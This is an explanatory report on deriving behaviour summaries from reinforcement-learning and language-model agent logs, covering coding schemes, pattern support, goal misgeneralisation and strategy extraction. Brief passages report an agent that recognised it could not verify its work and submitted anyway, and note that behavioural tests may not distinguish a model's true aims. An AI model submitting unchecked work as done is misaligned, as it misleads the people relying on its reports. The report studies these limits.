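# Summarising the behaviour of reinforcement-learning agents from action logs: what the summaries can and cannot show

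## What is logged and how a log becomes a summary

A behaviour summary is a short description of how an artificial agent acts, which an analyst derives from a log of many separate steps. The log of a game-playing program may contain thousands of button presses. A sentence such as "it usually fetches the key before it tries the door" is far easier to use, but to write it, an analyst must decide which presses to ignore, which to group together and what to name the groups. Another analyst could decide differently and write a different sentence about the same agent. This raises the question of when a summary describes the agent's strategy and when it describes the analyst's choices. An agent's strategy is what its choices depend on and how it reaches an outcome, including what it would do in situations that never came up in the log.

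Developers use these summaries to find out where failing attempts go wrong and to compare agents. Others want to know whether to trust an agent at all, which was the motive of Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2020), in *Explaining Conditions for Reinforcement Learning Behaviors from Real and Imagined Data*. Logs also serve safety monitoring, since, as Zheng and Yang (2027), in *TrajectoryDB*, point out, a series of actions can be unsafe although each action looks acceptable alone. (Some researchers show people selected video clips of an agent instead of symbols and counts.)

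### Agents, episodes and logs

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a program through trial, error and reward. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on the subject, sets out the parts. At each time step *t* the agent receives a description of its surroundings, the state *S*ₜ, and selects an action, *A*ₜ. The environment answers with a number, the reward *R*ₜ₊₁, and a new state. Over time this produces the series

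*S*₀, *A*₀, *R*₁, *S*₁, *A*₁, *R*₂, *S*₂, *A*₂, *R*₃, …

The policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Many tasks break into separate attempts, such as plays of a game or trips through a maze, and each attempt is called an episode. An action log is a time-ordered record of the agent's actions in an episode. It may also include the states before and after each action.

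Even an unedited log reflects choices that the environment's builder made about what counts as an action. In a driving exercise from Sutton and Barto's chapter, the actions could be presses on the accelerator, torques on the tyres, twitches of the driver's muscles or decisions about where to go. They call such choices of representation "more art than science".

Much of the recent work concerns language-model agents, in which a program runs a large language model in a loop. When the model's reply contains a tool call, such as a request to open a file or run a test, the program executes it and puts the result into the model's next input. The log contains the messages, replies, tool calls and their results, and often the model's settings and measurements of time and cost.

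This report covers language-model agents alongside game-playing agents partly because developers now train many of the underlying models by reinforcement learning as well as on text, and partly because there is a lot of evidence about them. An early comparison by Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, covered 120 runs (a run is one episode of a language-model agent), and *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites a later one with 9,374. Researchers have also restarted such agents partway through a run to test what mattered. Findings about one kind of agent do not necessarily apply to the other, because a coding agent's log contains named tools and written reasoning, while a game agent's may contain only moves such as "up" and "left".

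### An invented log

Suppose an agent plays a small maze game. It has to find a key, unlock a door and reach the exit before its steps run out, and it can collect coins on the way. One successful episode might leave this log:

| Step | Position before | Action | Result | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,1) | right | moved | 0 |
| 2 | (2,1) | right | moved | 0 |
| 3 | (3,1) | pick up | collected coin | +1 |
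| 4 | (3,1) | up | moved | 0 |
| 5 | (3,2) | up | hit wall | 0 |
| 6 | (3,2) | up | hit wall | 0 |
| 7 | (3,2) | right | moved | 0 |
| 8 | (4,2) | pick up | collected key | 0 |
| 9 | (4,2) | right | moved | 0 |
| 10 | (5,2) | use | opened door | 0 |
| 11 | (5,2) | right | reached exit | +10 |

Summarising such logs takes four steps: filtering out some entries, converting the rest to symbols, finding patterns among the symbols, and comparing successful episodes with unsuccessful ones.

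### Filtering

Five of the eleven entries are plain moves. An analyst interested in objects would probably drop them, which leaves a coin, two collisions with a wall, a key, a door and the exit. The collisions are harder to judge, because they may be noise or the best evidence in the log that the agent has not learned the wall positions well.

Bouzenia and Pradel sorted the actions of three coding agents into categories and excluded the 8.3% that fitted none. These included commands that the model had proposed but the agent's software had failed to parse. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of workflow, but an unparsed command is also a small failure that might matter to someone asking why a run went wrong.

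Some pattern-finding algorithms filter data automatically. *Mining Sequential Patterns* (Agrawal and Srikant, 1995), which introduced the problem using shop purchases, discards every purchase that contains no sufficiently common item before looking for longer patterns. This saves a lot of computation, but it also removes rare events, which can be the decisive ones in an agent's log. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, warns that if an analyst removes the decisive part of a log too early, later analysis cannot recover it.

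### Turning entries into symbols

The coding scheme is the set of rules for choosing which entries to keep and which symbol each one gets. Its alphabet is the set of available symbols. For the maze, let C stand for collecting a coin, B for bumping into a wall, K for collecting the key, L for trying the door while it is locked and D for opening it. Reaching the exit gets no symbol, because success in this game is defined as reaching the exit and the symbol would appear in every success. The episode above becomes C B B K D.

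An analyst may then collapse repeats, which gives C B K D. The shorter string is easier to compare with others, but it no longer shows that the agent walked into the same wall twice. Collapsing repeats would have removed one of Bouzenia and Pradel's main findings, that the failed runs in their data contained repetitive cycles, including identical actions with no follow-up.

Studies differ in how finely they label actions. Bouzenia and Pradel used eight categories: explore, locate, search, reproduce, generate fix, run tests, refactor and explain. They mapped known tools to categories automatically and sorted the rest, such as terminal commands, by hand. One author labelled these first, and several discussed the doubtful cases. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) uses labels at three levels. At the top level, both coding runs it compares are mostly "reasoning" and "executing". Only the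 finest labels show that at one point the agent acknowledged the need to verify its work, recognised that it could not, and submitted anyway.

Coarse labels can also reveal patterns that fine ones miss. In a 1996 sequel, also titled *Mining Sequential Patterns*, Srikant and Agrawal let an item count under its own name and under every broader category it belongs to. In their book-club example, two customers each bought Asimov's *Foundation* and later bought different Asimov novels. The two customers share that sequence of purchases only when the books are labelled by author instead of by title.

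Researchers also choose the unit in which they measure a run's length. Bouzenia and Pradel count a thought, the action after it and the action's result as one iteration. Majgaonkar and colleagues, in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025), count each of the three as a separate step, so the same run can be up to three times as long by their count.

### Finding patterns

Here are six invented episodes of the maze game, coded with the alphabet above and with repeats collapsed.

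| Episode | Symbols | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C B K D | success |
| 2 | K C D | success |
| 3 | C K D | success |
| 4 | L B L B C | failure |
| 5 | C B K | failure |
| 6 | B C K B D | failure |

A pattern is an ordered series of symbols that recurs across episodes. The simplest kind is the *n*-gram, a run of *n* consecutive symbols. Episode 1 contains three 2-grams (C B, B K and K D) and two 3-grams. A string of *m* symbols contains *m* − *n* + 1 *n*-grams.

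Choosing *n* involves a trade-off, because short n-grams are trivial and long ones rarely recur. Bouzenia and Pradel tried lengths of four, five and six and settled on four, which gave the richest set of recurring patterns. Their eight categories allow 8⁴ = 4,096 different 4-grams and 32,768 different 5-grams, but their 120 runs contained only 2,822 iterations in all.

The support of a pattern is the share of episodes that contain it:

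support(*p*) = (number of episodes containing *p*) ÷ (number of episodes)

Each episode counts once towards a pattern's support, however often the pattern occurs in it. In episode 4, the agent tries the locked door and then bumps into a wall, and it does this twice. The 2-gram L B therefore occurs twice in the data, but its support is one in six.

Support also depends on whether other symbols may come between the parts of a pattern. Agrawal and Srikant allowed gaps, so a customer who rents one film, then some others, then the sequel still supports the pattern "film, then sequel". The pattern "key, then door" has a support of four in six with gaps allowed (episodes 1, 2, 3 and 6), but only two in six if the symbols must be consecutive (episodes 1 and 3). Srikant and Agrawal's follow-up paper let the analyst set a maximum gap. In their book-club example, a limit of 30 days removed every pattern.

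### Comparing successes with failures

The last step is to compute the same figures separately for the two outcomes. For the maze game the result depends heavily on decisions already taken:

| Pattern and coding | Successes (of 3) | Failures (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Key, later door; gaps allowed | 3 | 1 |
| Key directly before door; bumps kept | 2 | 0 |
| Key directly before door; bumps filtered out | 2 | 1 |
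| Any item directly before door; coins and keys share a symbol, bumps kept | 3 | 0 |

An analyst who published only the last row would report a pattern that separates successes from failures perfectly, but would have got it by treating coins as keys. Six episodes are too few to prove anything about an agent. But the four rows describe the same behaviour, so the differences between them are labelling artefacts, which are features of a summary that come from the coding scheme and would change under another reasonable one.

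The analyst also has to define success. If opening the door were enough, episode 6 would count as a success, and "key, later door" would appear in all four successes and neither failure. This would look impressive but mean little, because opening the door would be part of both the pattern and the outcome. Definitions can differ within a single study. Bouzenia and Pradel followed the original evaluations of their three agents. For two of them, a repair succeeded if it passed the tests. For the third, a person also had to confirm that the repair was equivalent to the human developer's.

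*Gym-Anything* (2026), which studies agents that operate ordinary software, reports support, which it calls "presence rate", and the average share of a run's steps that show the pattern. Agents abandon the graphical interface for other tools in 38% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. They save or export a file in 33% of failed runs and 52% of successful ones. Part of this second gap arises because an agent has to get near the end of the task before it has anything to save.

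*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho and colleagues, 2026) measures, in bits, how uncertain the next symbol in a log is. For one coding agent the figure was 2.16 bits with no context, 1.06 given the previous symbol, 0.80 given the previous two and 0.79 given three. Successful and failed runs were almost equally predictable, within 0.07 bits of each other given three symbols of context. Cho and colleagues conclude that both kinds of run share one structure and differ in how often each transition occurs. This does not quite follow, since two quite different sets of habits can be equally predictable. If they are right, though, analysts should compare how often patterns occur, because checking only whether they occur may miss much of the difference between successful and failed runs.

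### Three claims and the logs they need

An analyst can use the finished summary to support three claims of very different strength.

The weakest claim is about what the agent did, for instance that it collected the key and later opened the door in four episodes out of six. Supporting it requires the actions in order and their results, because "use" is the same button press whether the door opens or is locked. It also requires the coding scheme, so that somebody else can repeat the count.

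A claim about which behaviours went with success requires a log that records the outcome of every episode, including failures, and the task and agent each episode came from. Without the task and agent, the result can come from a confounder, which is something that affects both the behaviour and the outcome, such as the difficulty of the task. Mehtiyev and Assunção found in *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) that the familiar link between failure and longer runs reverses within tasks that only some agents solve.

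People usually want a summary to explain why the agent acted as it did. That requires at least the states, because a policy chooses actions based on the state. Acharya and colleagues used states to explain the behaviour of an agent that moved around an 8 × 8 grid, collecting fuel and heading for a goal while an adversary chased it. They defined milestones, such as reaching a fuel pod, and labelled every step with the next milestone the agent reached. From the states they computed 132 features, mostly locations and distances, and trained a decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions) on them to predict the label. One branch predicted that an agent closer to the goal than to the fuel pod nearest the goal would go straight to the goal.

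The tree's rule about the nearest pod describes a regularity in the agent's behaviour, although it reads like a reason. The agent's actual decision procedure is known, and it contains no such rule. At every step the agent generated possible sequences of moves, ranked them by predicted reward and took the first move of the best one. The regularity may be useful to a user, but it could fail on a different map. The tree predicted 78% of labels correctly on test data from the real environment, but only 44% when each kind of label counted equally, because it did poorly on the rarer ones. The labels are also assigned in hindsight, so an agent that sets out for one pod and ends up at another gets the label of the pod it reached. Acharya and colleagues say they use the word "strategy" loosely.

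The maze game has the same problem in a simpler form. One agent might search for keys, while another always walks the same route and picks up whatever it steps on. If the key always lies on that route, their logs can be identical. Moving the key off the route would distinguish the two agents. Wang and colleagues therefore treat an association found in logs as a hypothesis about the cause, which researchers can test by changing the suspected factor and rerunning the agent.

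A language-model agent's log may contain the model's written reasoning, which could make the agent's behaviour easier to summarise. However, many logging systems do not record this reasoning, and some tools reconstruct plausible reasoning from the inputs and outputs. This reconstruction is an inference and adds no new observation to the log. Even recorded reasoning may not match what the agent does. Bouzenia and Pradel compared each thought with the action that followed and found some mismatches.

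## What is lost when actions are turned into symbols

Coding shortens a log by treating different steps as the same. A coding scheme is a function that maps each logged step to a symbol in the alphabet, or to a blank if the analyst drops that step. Applying it to every step of a log *x* gives a coded log *c*(*x*), and the analyst computes a summary *s* from the coded logs alone.

### Policies that no summary can tell apart

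Suppose two policies attempt the same tasks and produce every possible coded log with the same probability. Then no summary of those coded logs can tell the policies apart. For any result *v* that the summary might give,

P₁(*s* = *v*) = Σ P₁(*y*) = Σ P₂(*y*) = P₂(*s* = *v*),

where both sums run over the coded logs *y* that lead to *v*. That is the whole proof. It works equally well if *y* stands for a batch of thousands of separate episodes, so neither more data nor a cleverer method of analysis will help.

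In the maze game, one agent might walk straight to the key while another wanders for twenty steps first. If the analyst drops plain moves, both can be recorded as K D every time, although the wandering agent would run out of steps in a larger maze.

A more general result from information theory, the data-processing inequality, is that processing data cannot add information about their source. A summary of the coded logs therefore cannot contain more information about which policy produced them than the logs do. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, applies the same reasoning to safety tests of language models. If two hypotheses about a model's aims predict the same test data with the same probabilities, no decision rule based on those data can distinguish them, whether the data are full transcripts, scores or summaries.

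If two agents attempt the same tasks and their coded logs differ by more than chance, their behaviour differs too, although the analyst's description of the difference may still depend on the coding scheme. Similar coded logs do not show that two agents behave alike, because the coding may have removed the differences between them.

### Three verdicts on the same two episodes

A hypothetical robot can scan a room (S) or push a box (P). In a successful episode, it scans six times and then pushes. In a failed one, it scans and then pushes, three times in a row.

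| Measure | Success: SSSSSSP | Failure: SPSPSP | Verdict on the success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps spent scanning | 6 | 3 | more scanning |
| Unbroken runs of scanning | 1 | 3 | less scanning |
| Scanning as a share of symbols, repeats collapsed | 1/2 | 1/2 | the same |

All three rows are correct, but a developer who saw only the top row might train the robot to scan more, and one who saw only the middle row might train it to scan less often.

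The top row measures time, and the middle row measures how often the robot went back to scanning after doing something else. The difference in the middle row may be a result of failure, because if a successful push ends the episode, a robot whose pushes fail has more chances to go back and scan.

The bottom row is not useful, because its "equal" verdict is an artefact of the labelling. With only two symbols, a string without repeats has to alternate, so every episode that starts with a scan and ends with a push will score exactly one half.

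Sociologists have the same difficulty in social sequence analysis, where they code people's lives as strings of states such as single, cohabiting and married. Two strings can differ in the order of the states, how long each lasts or when it happens. Studer compared ways of measuring the distance between strings and concluded that none is best for every purpose, because the choice depends on which of these differences the researcher cares about.

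### Complete logs that fit several goals

Even a log that kept every step, and so lost nothing to coding, could fit several accounts of the agent's goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Only the coin earned a reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent became good at reaching the coin, so a log of its training would contain one collected coin after another. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that in new conditions the agent keeps its skills but acts as if it were pursuing a different reward.

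The agent could still have been heading for the wall rather than simply running right. To test this, the researchers made the end wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through and kept going right every time. Training also used a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward was still to come, and its estimates were highest just before the wall. The two networks had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, and a log of the agent's moves would show only one of them.

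A success rate can suggest that an agent is pursuing a goal when it may not be. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up on the same game, reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a program that cycled at random through three ways of moving right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in a maze where an agent needs keys to open chests and is rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was useful, and "it fetches keys in order to open chests" would have fitted the log. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

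More varied training makes this less likely. Placing the coin at random in 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. Such variation also makes the logs more informative, because they then include episodes in which seeking the coin and running right lead to different moves.

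### How far behaviour determines a reward

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that many different rewards fit the same behaviour, even with unlimited data and an agent that either acts optimally or makes errors of a known kind.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Suppose the maze game pays 10 points for reaching the exit (and ignore the coins). An alternative pays 5 for picking up the key and 5 for reaching the exit with it, but takes 5 away if time runs out while the agent holds the key. Leaving aside any discount for later rewards, every possible episode earns the same total under both schemes, so no behaviour could reveal whether the agent "values" the key. The general method, called potential shaping, adds

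γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

to the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s*′. Here γ is the discount rate and Φ is any function that gives each state a number, with zero for states that end the episode. In the example, Φ is 5 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise. Over an episode the additions cancel out, apart from a constant that depends on the starting state. The best behaviour therefore stays the same in every environment, and an analyst who wants only to predict the agent can ignore the difference.

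Other ambiguities matter once the environment changes. Suppose a lever opens a red door or a blue door with equal chance. An agent that gets 10 points from the red door and none from the blue one expects 5 points from pulling the lever. So does an agent that gets 5 points from either door. The two agents will behave alike while the odds stay even, and a log of any length will fit both. If the lever began to open the blue door more often, the first agent would have less reason to pull it. Skalse and colleagues prove that whenever the effects of actions change in this way, a reward inferred beforehand can be wrong by any amount, provided that rewards can depend on where an action leads, as they do here. They suggest that logs from several environments could narrow the possibilities.

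*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, for patients whose blood pressure also affects the outcome. Two models of the illness agree on every observation of treatment, blood pressure and outcome, but disagree about patients who take another drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Under one model, treatment A works for one in five of these patients and B for four in five. Under the other, A works for four in five and B for two in five. An observer who does not know which model the AI has learned cannot predict which treatment it will choose for these patients.

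The observations narrow the possible range of the AI's estimate of B's success rate minus A's to between −0.4 and +0.8. In other cases the range is narrow enough to rule out a decision, which is more likely if the new condition was already common in the observed data. These results assume that the AI correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the original environment and then makes the best choice, which real agents often fail to do.

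Experiments suggest that agents' goals are fairly consistent but depend on their training history. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents in mazes, some to find one coloured shape and others to find one and then, in a second stage, another. They then tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, with 276 different pairs and 100 episodes per pair. Each agent's choices came close to a consistent ranking. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in the remaining pairs about 90% of the time. But preferences from the first stage of training survived the second, and when the two goals shared a colour or shape, swapping the order of the stages could change an agent's preferences considerably. A log of the last training task would not show these effects of earlier training.

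There is also no simple rule about which feature an agent will follow. Brown and Young's agents relied more on shape than on colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line and then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

Some properties are much easier to infer than others. *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, a 2025 paper on agents in a navigation task, identified the agents' motivations almost perfectly from their observed actions, but identified their belief systems correctly less than half the time. One reason was that an agent could keep behaving neutrally indefinitely.

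### Using a finer alphabet

Analysts can avoid some of the losses from coding by using more symbols. If a finer scheme only splits existing symbols, it can separate every pair of policies that the old scheme could, and usually some more.

Finer labels make each pattern rarer, which increases the standard error of its support relative to the estimate. Suppose a pattern occurs in 40 of 100 episodes. The standard error, a measure of how much the support would vary by chance, is √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 100), or about 5 percentage points, which is an eighth of the estimate. If finer labels split the pattern into eight equally common versions, each occurs in about 5 episodes and has a standard error of about 2 points, which is more than two-fifths of the estimate.

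The number of possible patterns also grows quickly with the number of symbols. One scheme for coding agents uses thirteen symbols, which allow 28,561 patterns of four symbols, about seven times as many as Bouzenia and Pradel's eight categories allow. An analyst who tests a thousand patterns at the usual 5% threshold should expect about fifty to look significant even if none of them is related to success.

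Andrade, Fasang and colleagues, in *Typologies in Sequence Analysis*, measured how alphabet size affects a related task, sorting life histories into groups. They tested alphabets of three to twelve states on 540,000 samples of artificial histories with a known number of groups and 135,000 samples from a German family survey. In the artificial data, larger alphabets generally made it easier to find the right number of groups. In the survey data, they improved the chance of finding exactly the best number but reduced the chance of getting within one of it. Andrade and colleagues suspect that rare states, such as having children while living apart from a partner, caused this reduction. They conclude that extra states help only if they are reasonably frequent and relevant to the question, and advise researchers to compare several alphabets.

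Counting groups differs from describing a strategy, but analysts of agent logs face the same shortage of data per pattern. A finer alphabet also cannot show which goal an agent has if the complete log fits several. For example, a record of every pixel in the original CoinRun levels would have fitted both "get the coin" and "run right".

### When a coarse summary is enough

A better defence of summaries is that a coarse one can be true and can fully answer a particular question. Skalse and colleagues make this precise for rewards, where ambiguity does no harm if every reward that fits the data gives the same result in the intended use. By the same test, a coding scheme is good enough for a question if any two logs that it codes identically have the same answer. From the symbols K and D, a reader can tell whether the maze agent collected the key before it opened the door, but not whether it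 took a sensible route.

*Induction of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2019) uses a coarse scheme to learn which subgoals make up a task. In one task, the agent must fetch coffee and take it to an office. The program labels each square the agent visits by what is there, so one successful episode becomes "nothing, coffee, nothing, nothing, office". It can then collapse repeats, leaving "nothing, coffee, nothing, office". The shorter string no longer shows how many empty squares the agent crossed, but the program does not need that number to learn the subgoals.

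An analyst can also merge states in which the agent behaves similarly. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) does this and draws a graph of how the agent moves between the merged states. The graph is much simpler than the policy, but it can still help answer questions such as whether some feature of the surroundings affects what the agent does.

Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Intention-aware policy graphs* that faithful summaries tend to be harder to read. In their method, the user chooses a way of describing states, measures how complex and how reliable the resulting summary is, and tries another description if the balance is poor. This is a good way to choose a description, but it does not by itself show whether a conclusion depends on that choice.

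### Repeating the analysis under other schemes

An analyst can check which conclusions depend on the coding scheme by rerunning the analysis under several reasonable schemes. The most thorough example comes from process mining, a field that reconstructs how organisations work from their event logs. In *A Method for Debugging Process Discovery Pipelines*, Klinkmüller, Seeliger and colleagues (2021) began with a Dutch hospital's log of 1,050 sepsis cases. They tried both options for two ordinary choices: whether to drop cases shorter than a day, and whether to merge the various labels for discharging a patient. The four combinations gave four different models of the treatment process. In one, three registration steps came first, in any order, while in two others they were optional and ran alongside treatment. The models scored between 82% and 93% on a standard measure of fit, which gave little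 indication of how much they differed.

The researchers then sampled 1,000 combinations of settings, including a third setting that controlled how much rare behaviour the algorithm ignored. They compared each resulting model with a baseline, and on average 57% of the relations between pairs of activities matched. The rule that two particular registration steps come before everything else held in only 8% of the models, and the rule that discharge comes at the end held in 21%. The three settings also interacted, so changing them one at a time could have been misleading.

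A second test used logs of building-permit applications from five Dutch municipalities. Small changes to the period covered left agreement with the baseline above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers also varied whether to merge activities into broader categories, agreement stayed above 0.7. Filtering out infrequent behaviour lowered it to below 0.5. The researchers merged activities using a clear hierarchy already in the data, and agent logs often lack such a hierarchy. Still, the result suggests that people who summarise agents' behaviour should worry at least as much about what they filter out as about how they label the rest.

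Removing part of a log sometimes does little harm to the explanations based on it. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Process Explanations under Progressive Behavioral-Input Reduction*, van Oerle, Bemthuis and Bukhsh (2025) had a language model explain factory processes from smaller and smaller parts of a log. Explanations based on the first 100,000 events scored 7.92 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.95 for full logs of roughly 244,000 to 346,000 events. However, the logs came from a simulation, and another language model did the scoring.

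When a language model assigns the symbols, its settings are part of the coding scheme too. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) defines a risk as the probability of reaching a false conclusion after picking at random among reasonable models, prompts, sampling settings and rules for converting output into labels. A researcher must know the right conclusion to calculate this risk. An analyst who does not know it can still report the share of reasonable schemes under which a finding holds. A high share does not rule out a fault in the log or an ambiguity about the agent's goal, because every scheme starts from the same record.

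In the scan-and-push example, the claim "the successful episode had more scanning" fails this check because it reverses when the analyst counts unbroken runs. A more specific claim, that the robot in the successful episode finished scanning before its first push, holds under both codings. It is true of SSSSSSP and of SP, the same episode with repeats collapsed, and false of SPSPSP under either coding. Only a scheme that discarded the order of events, or one of the two symbols, would hide the difference.

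## Extracting strategies by comparing episodes that reach an event with episodes that do not

An analyst can use the episodes to decide part of the coding scheme. They pick an event, such as killing an enemy, collect episodes with and without it, and keep only the symbols that are more common in the episodes with it. Vadakattu, Blom and Pearce (2023), in *Strategy Extraction in Single-agent Games*, did this for agents trained on three video games.

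They wanted summaries that an agent could carry from one game to another. For example, "collect a power-up to defeat a ghost" in Pacman might become "collect an item to defeat an enemy" in another game. They define a strategy as a partial series of events that leads to the chosen event, and it may include unnecessary events. Such a series does not necessarily show what the agent's choices depend on.

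### Scoring the events

The researchers built simple text versions of the games and trained an agent on each for up to 50,000 episodes. In their Pacman, the agent moves through a maze collecting dots and power-ups. After collecting a power-up, it can kill a ghost by moving onto it within the next five moves. The alphabet has four events: move, collect dot, collect power-up and kill ghost.

To choose which events to explain, they ran the trained agent for 100 episodes, took the average reward over the first 50, and searched the other 50 for single events that earned more than that average. In Pacman the average was 11. A power-up earned 50 and a ghost 200 or 400, so both qualified. They call this an average episode reward, but it is probably an average per step, since any episode in which a ghost dies earns at least 250. Staying alive cannot qualify under this rule, because no single event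 in the log earns a reward for it.

For each chosen event, they collected two sets of episodes. They took the positive episodes from the trained agent and cut each one off when the event occurred. For the negative episodes, they ran an agent that picked its moves at random, and kept whole episodes in which the event never happened. They used a random agent because a well-trained one may reach the event almost every time, and the method needs equal numbers of positive and negative episodes.

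A random agent can wander for a long time, so its episodes were often longer. The researchers therefore sampled a length from the positive episodes, cut a piece of that length from a longer negative episode, and repeated this until the two sets were the same size. They skipped this step if the negative episodes were shorter on average.

Each event *e* then gets a score,

score(*e*) = max(0, *f*₊(*e*) − *f*₋(*e*)),

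where *f*₊ is the share of positive episodes that contain the event and *f*₋ is the share of negative ones. There are two special cases. An event that never occurs in the negative episodes scores 1, and an event that never occurs in the positive episodes scores 0. For killing a ghost in Pacman, their worked example gives these scores:

| Event | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Move | 0 | no more common in positive episodes |
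| Collect dot | 0.1 | slightly more common in positive episodes |
| Collect power-up | 0.8 | in 100% of positive and 20% of negative episodes |
| Kill ghost | 1 | in every positive episode and no negative one, by definition |

The researchers then removed every event that scored below 0.1, including the moves. The dots scored exactly 0.1, so they stayed in.

### Aligning the episodes

Next, they made a group for each remaining event, containing every positive episode in which that event occurs, so one episode can belong to several groups. The grouping is meant to separate different ways of reaching the same result, such as killing a monster with a gun or with a sword. Within each group, they compared the shortest episode with each of the others, and each comparison produced a candidate strategy.

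Vadakattu and colleagues made the comparisons with a modified version of the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which biologists use to find similar stretches in two DNA or protein sequences. The original algorithm fills in a table with one sequence along each side. Matching letters raise the alignment score, mismatches usually lower it, and skipping a letter subtracts a gap penalty. Vadakattu and colleagues weighted each match by the event's score and dropped the gap penalty, because they did not care how much happened between two important events.

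If skipping is free, mismatches never need to be used, and the rule for the cell in row *i* and column *j* becomes

*H*(*i*, *j*) = max{ *H*(*i*−1, *j*), *H*(*i*, *j*−1), *H*(*i*−1, *j*−1) + *w* if the two events match },

where *w* is the event's score. In other words, the algorithm finds the highest-scoring series of events that occurs in both episodes in the same order. Suppose one Pacman episode, with its moves removed, is "dot, power-up, ghost" and another is "power-up, dot, ghost":

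| | (start) | Power-up | Dot | Ghost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(start)** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Dot** | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Power-up** | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| **Ghost** | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

Tracing the 1.8 in the bottom corner back through the cells that produced it gives "power-up, ghost". The two episodes also share "dot, ghost", but that series scores only 1.1.

### Results over 50 runs

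Vadakattu and colleagues repeated the whole procedure 50 times for each game, with 100 positive and 100 negative episodes each time. In Dungeon Crawler, the agent searches a maze for a key that opens the exit, and can kill monsters if it has picked up a gun or a sword. In Bank Heist, it robs banks while avoiding police cars, which it can destroy with dynamite. These are some of the strategies they extracted:

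| Game | Event | Strategy | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman | Kill a ghost | power-up, ghost | 100% |
| Dungeon Crawler | Kill a monster | gun, monster | 98% |
| | | sword, monster | 98% |
| | | key, monster | 88% |
| | Collect the key | gun, key | 100% |
| | Unlock the door | sword, key and monster in any order, then door | 100% |
| | | key, door | 68% |
| Bank Heist | Destroy a police car | rob bank, drop dynamite, destroy car | 100% |
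| | | rob bank, destroy car | 98% |

The percentages measure how reliably the procedure finds a strategy, not how often the agent follows it. A strategy counts as found in a run if a single comparison produces it, so 100% could come from only one pair of episodes in each run.

The Pacman result is correct, but it mainly describes the game. An agent cannot kill a ghost in this version without a power-up, so the method would extract the same strategy from an agent that killed ghosts only by accident. The series "key, door" is also required by the rules of its game, yet it appeared in only 68% of runs. The trained agent usually killed monsters on its way to the door, and two episodes that share a weapon and a dead monster will align on a longer series.

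"Key, monster" is more doubtful, because the key does not help to kill anything. It may have arisen from the way episodes were grouped. With 100 episodes in each set, the key's score for this event averaged 0.22 and never fell below 0.13, so the key always passed the filter and got its own group. If one episode in that group has a gun and another a sword, they may share only the key and the monster. Vadakattu and colleagues do not discuss this strategy, but they explain similar ones for the door by noting that the agent does best when it both kills monsters and unlocks the door.

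Alignment can also omit a step that matters. In Bank Heist, dynamite is the agent's weapon against police cars, but a strategy without it appeared in 98% of runs. This could happen if the agent dropped dynamite before the robbery in one episode and after it in the other, since a common series can then include only the robbery or the dynamite.

The scores also depend on the number of episodes. These are the averages for killing a monster:

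| Episodes in each set | Sword | Gun | Key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 200 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.22 |

With 10 episodes, the key looks almost as important as the weapons. The special case for events missing from the negative episodes probably explains this. If a random agent collected the key in 5% of the shortened episodes, there would be about a 60% chance that it never did so in ten episodes, and the key would then score 1. With fifty episodes, the chance would be only about 8%. The key's highest score with 10 episodes was in fact 1, and only the special case can give that score to an event other than the target.

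The same rule can mislead in large samples. An event that occurs in one of 100 positive episodes and in no negative episodes scores 1, higher than the power-up's 0.8, whereas the plain difference would score it 0.01. The more events an analyst scores, the more such flukes will turn up.

### What the negative episodes measure

Vadakattu and colleagues compare episodes in which a trained agent reached the event with episodes in which a random agent did not. The two sets therefore differ in both agent and outcome, and a high score could reflect either difference.

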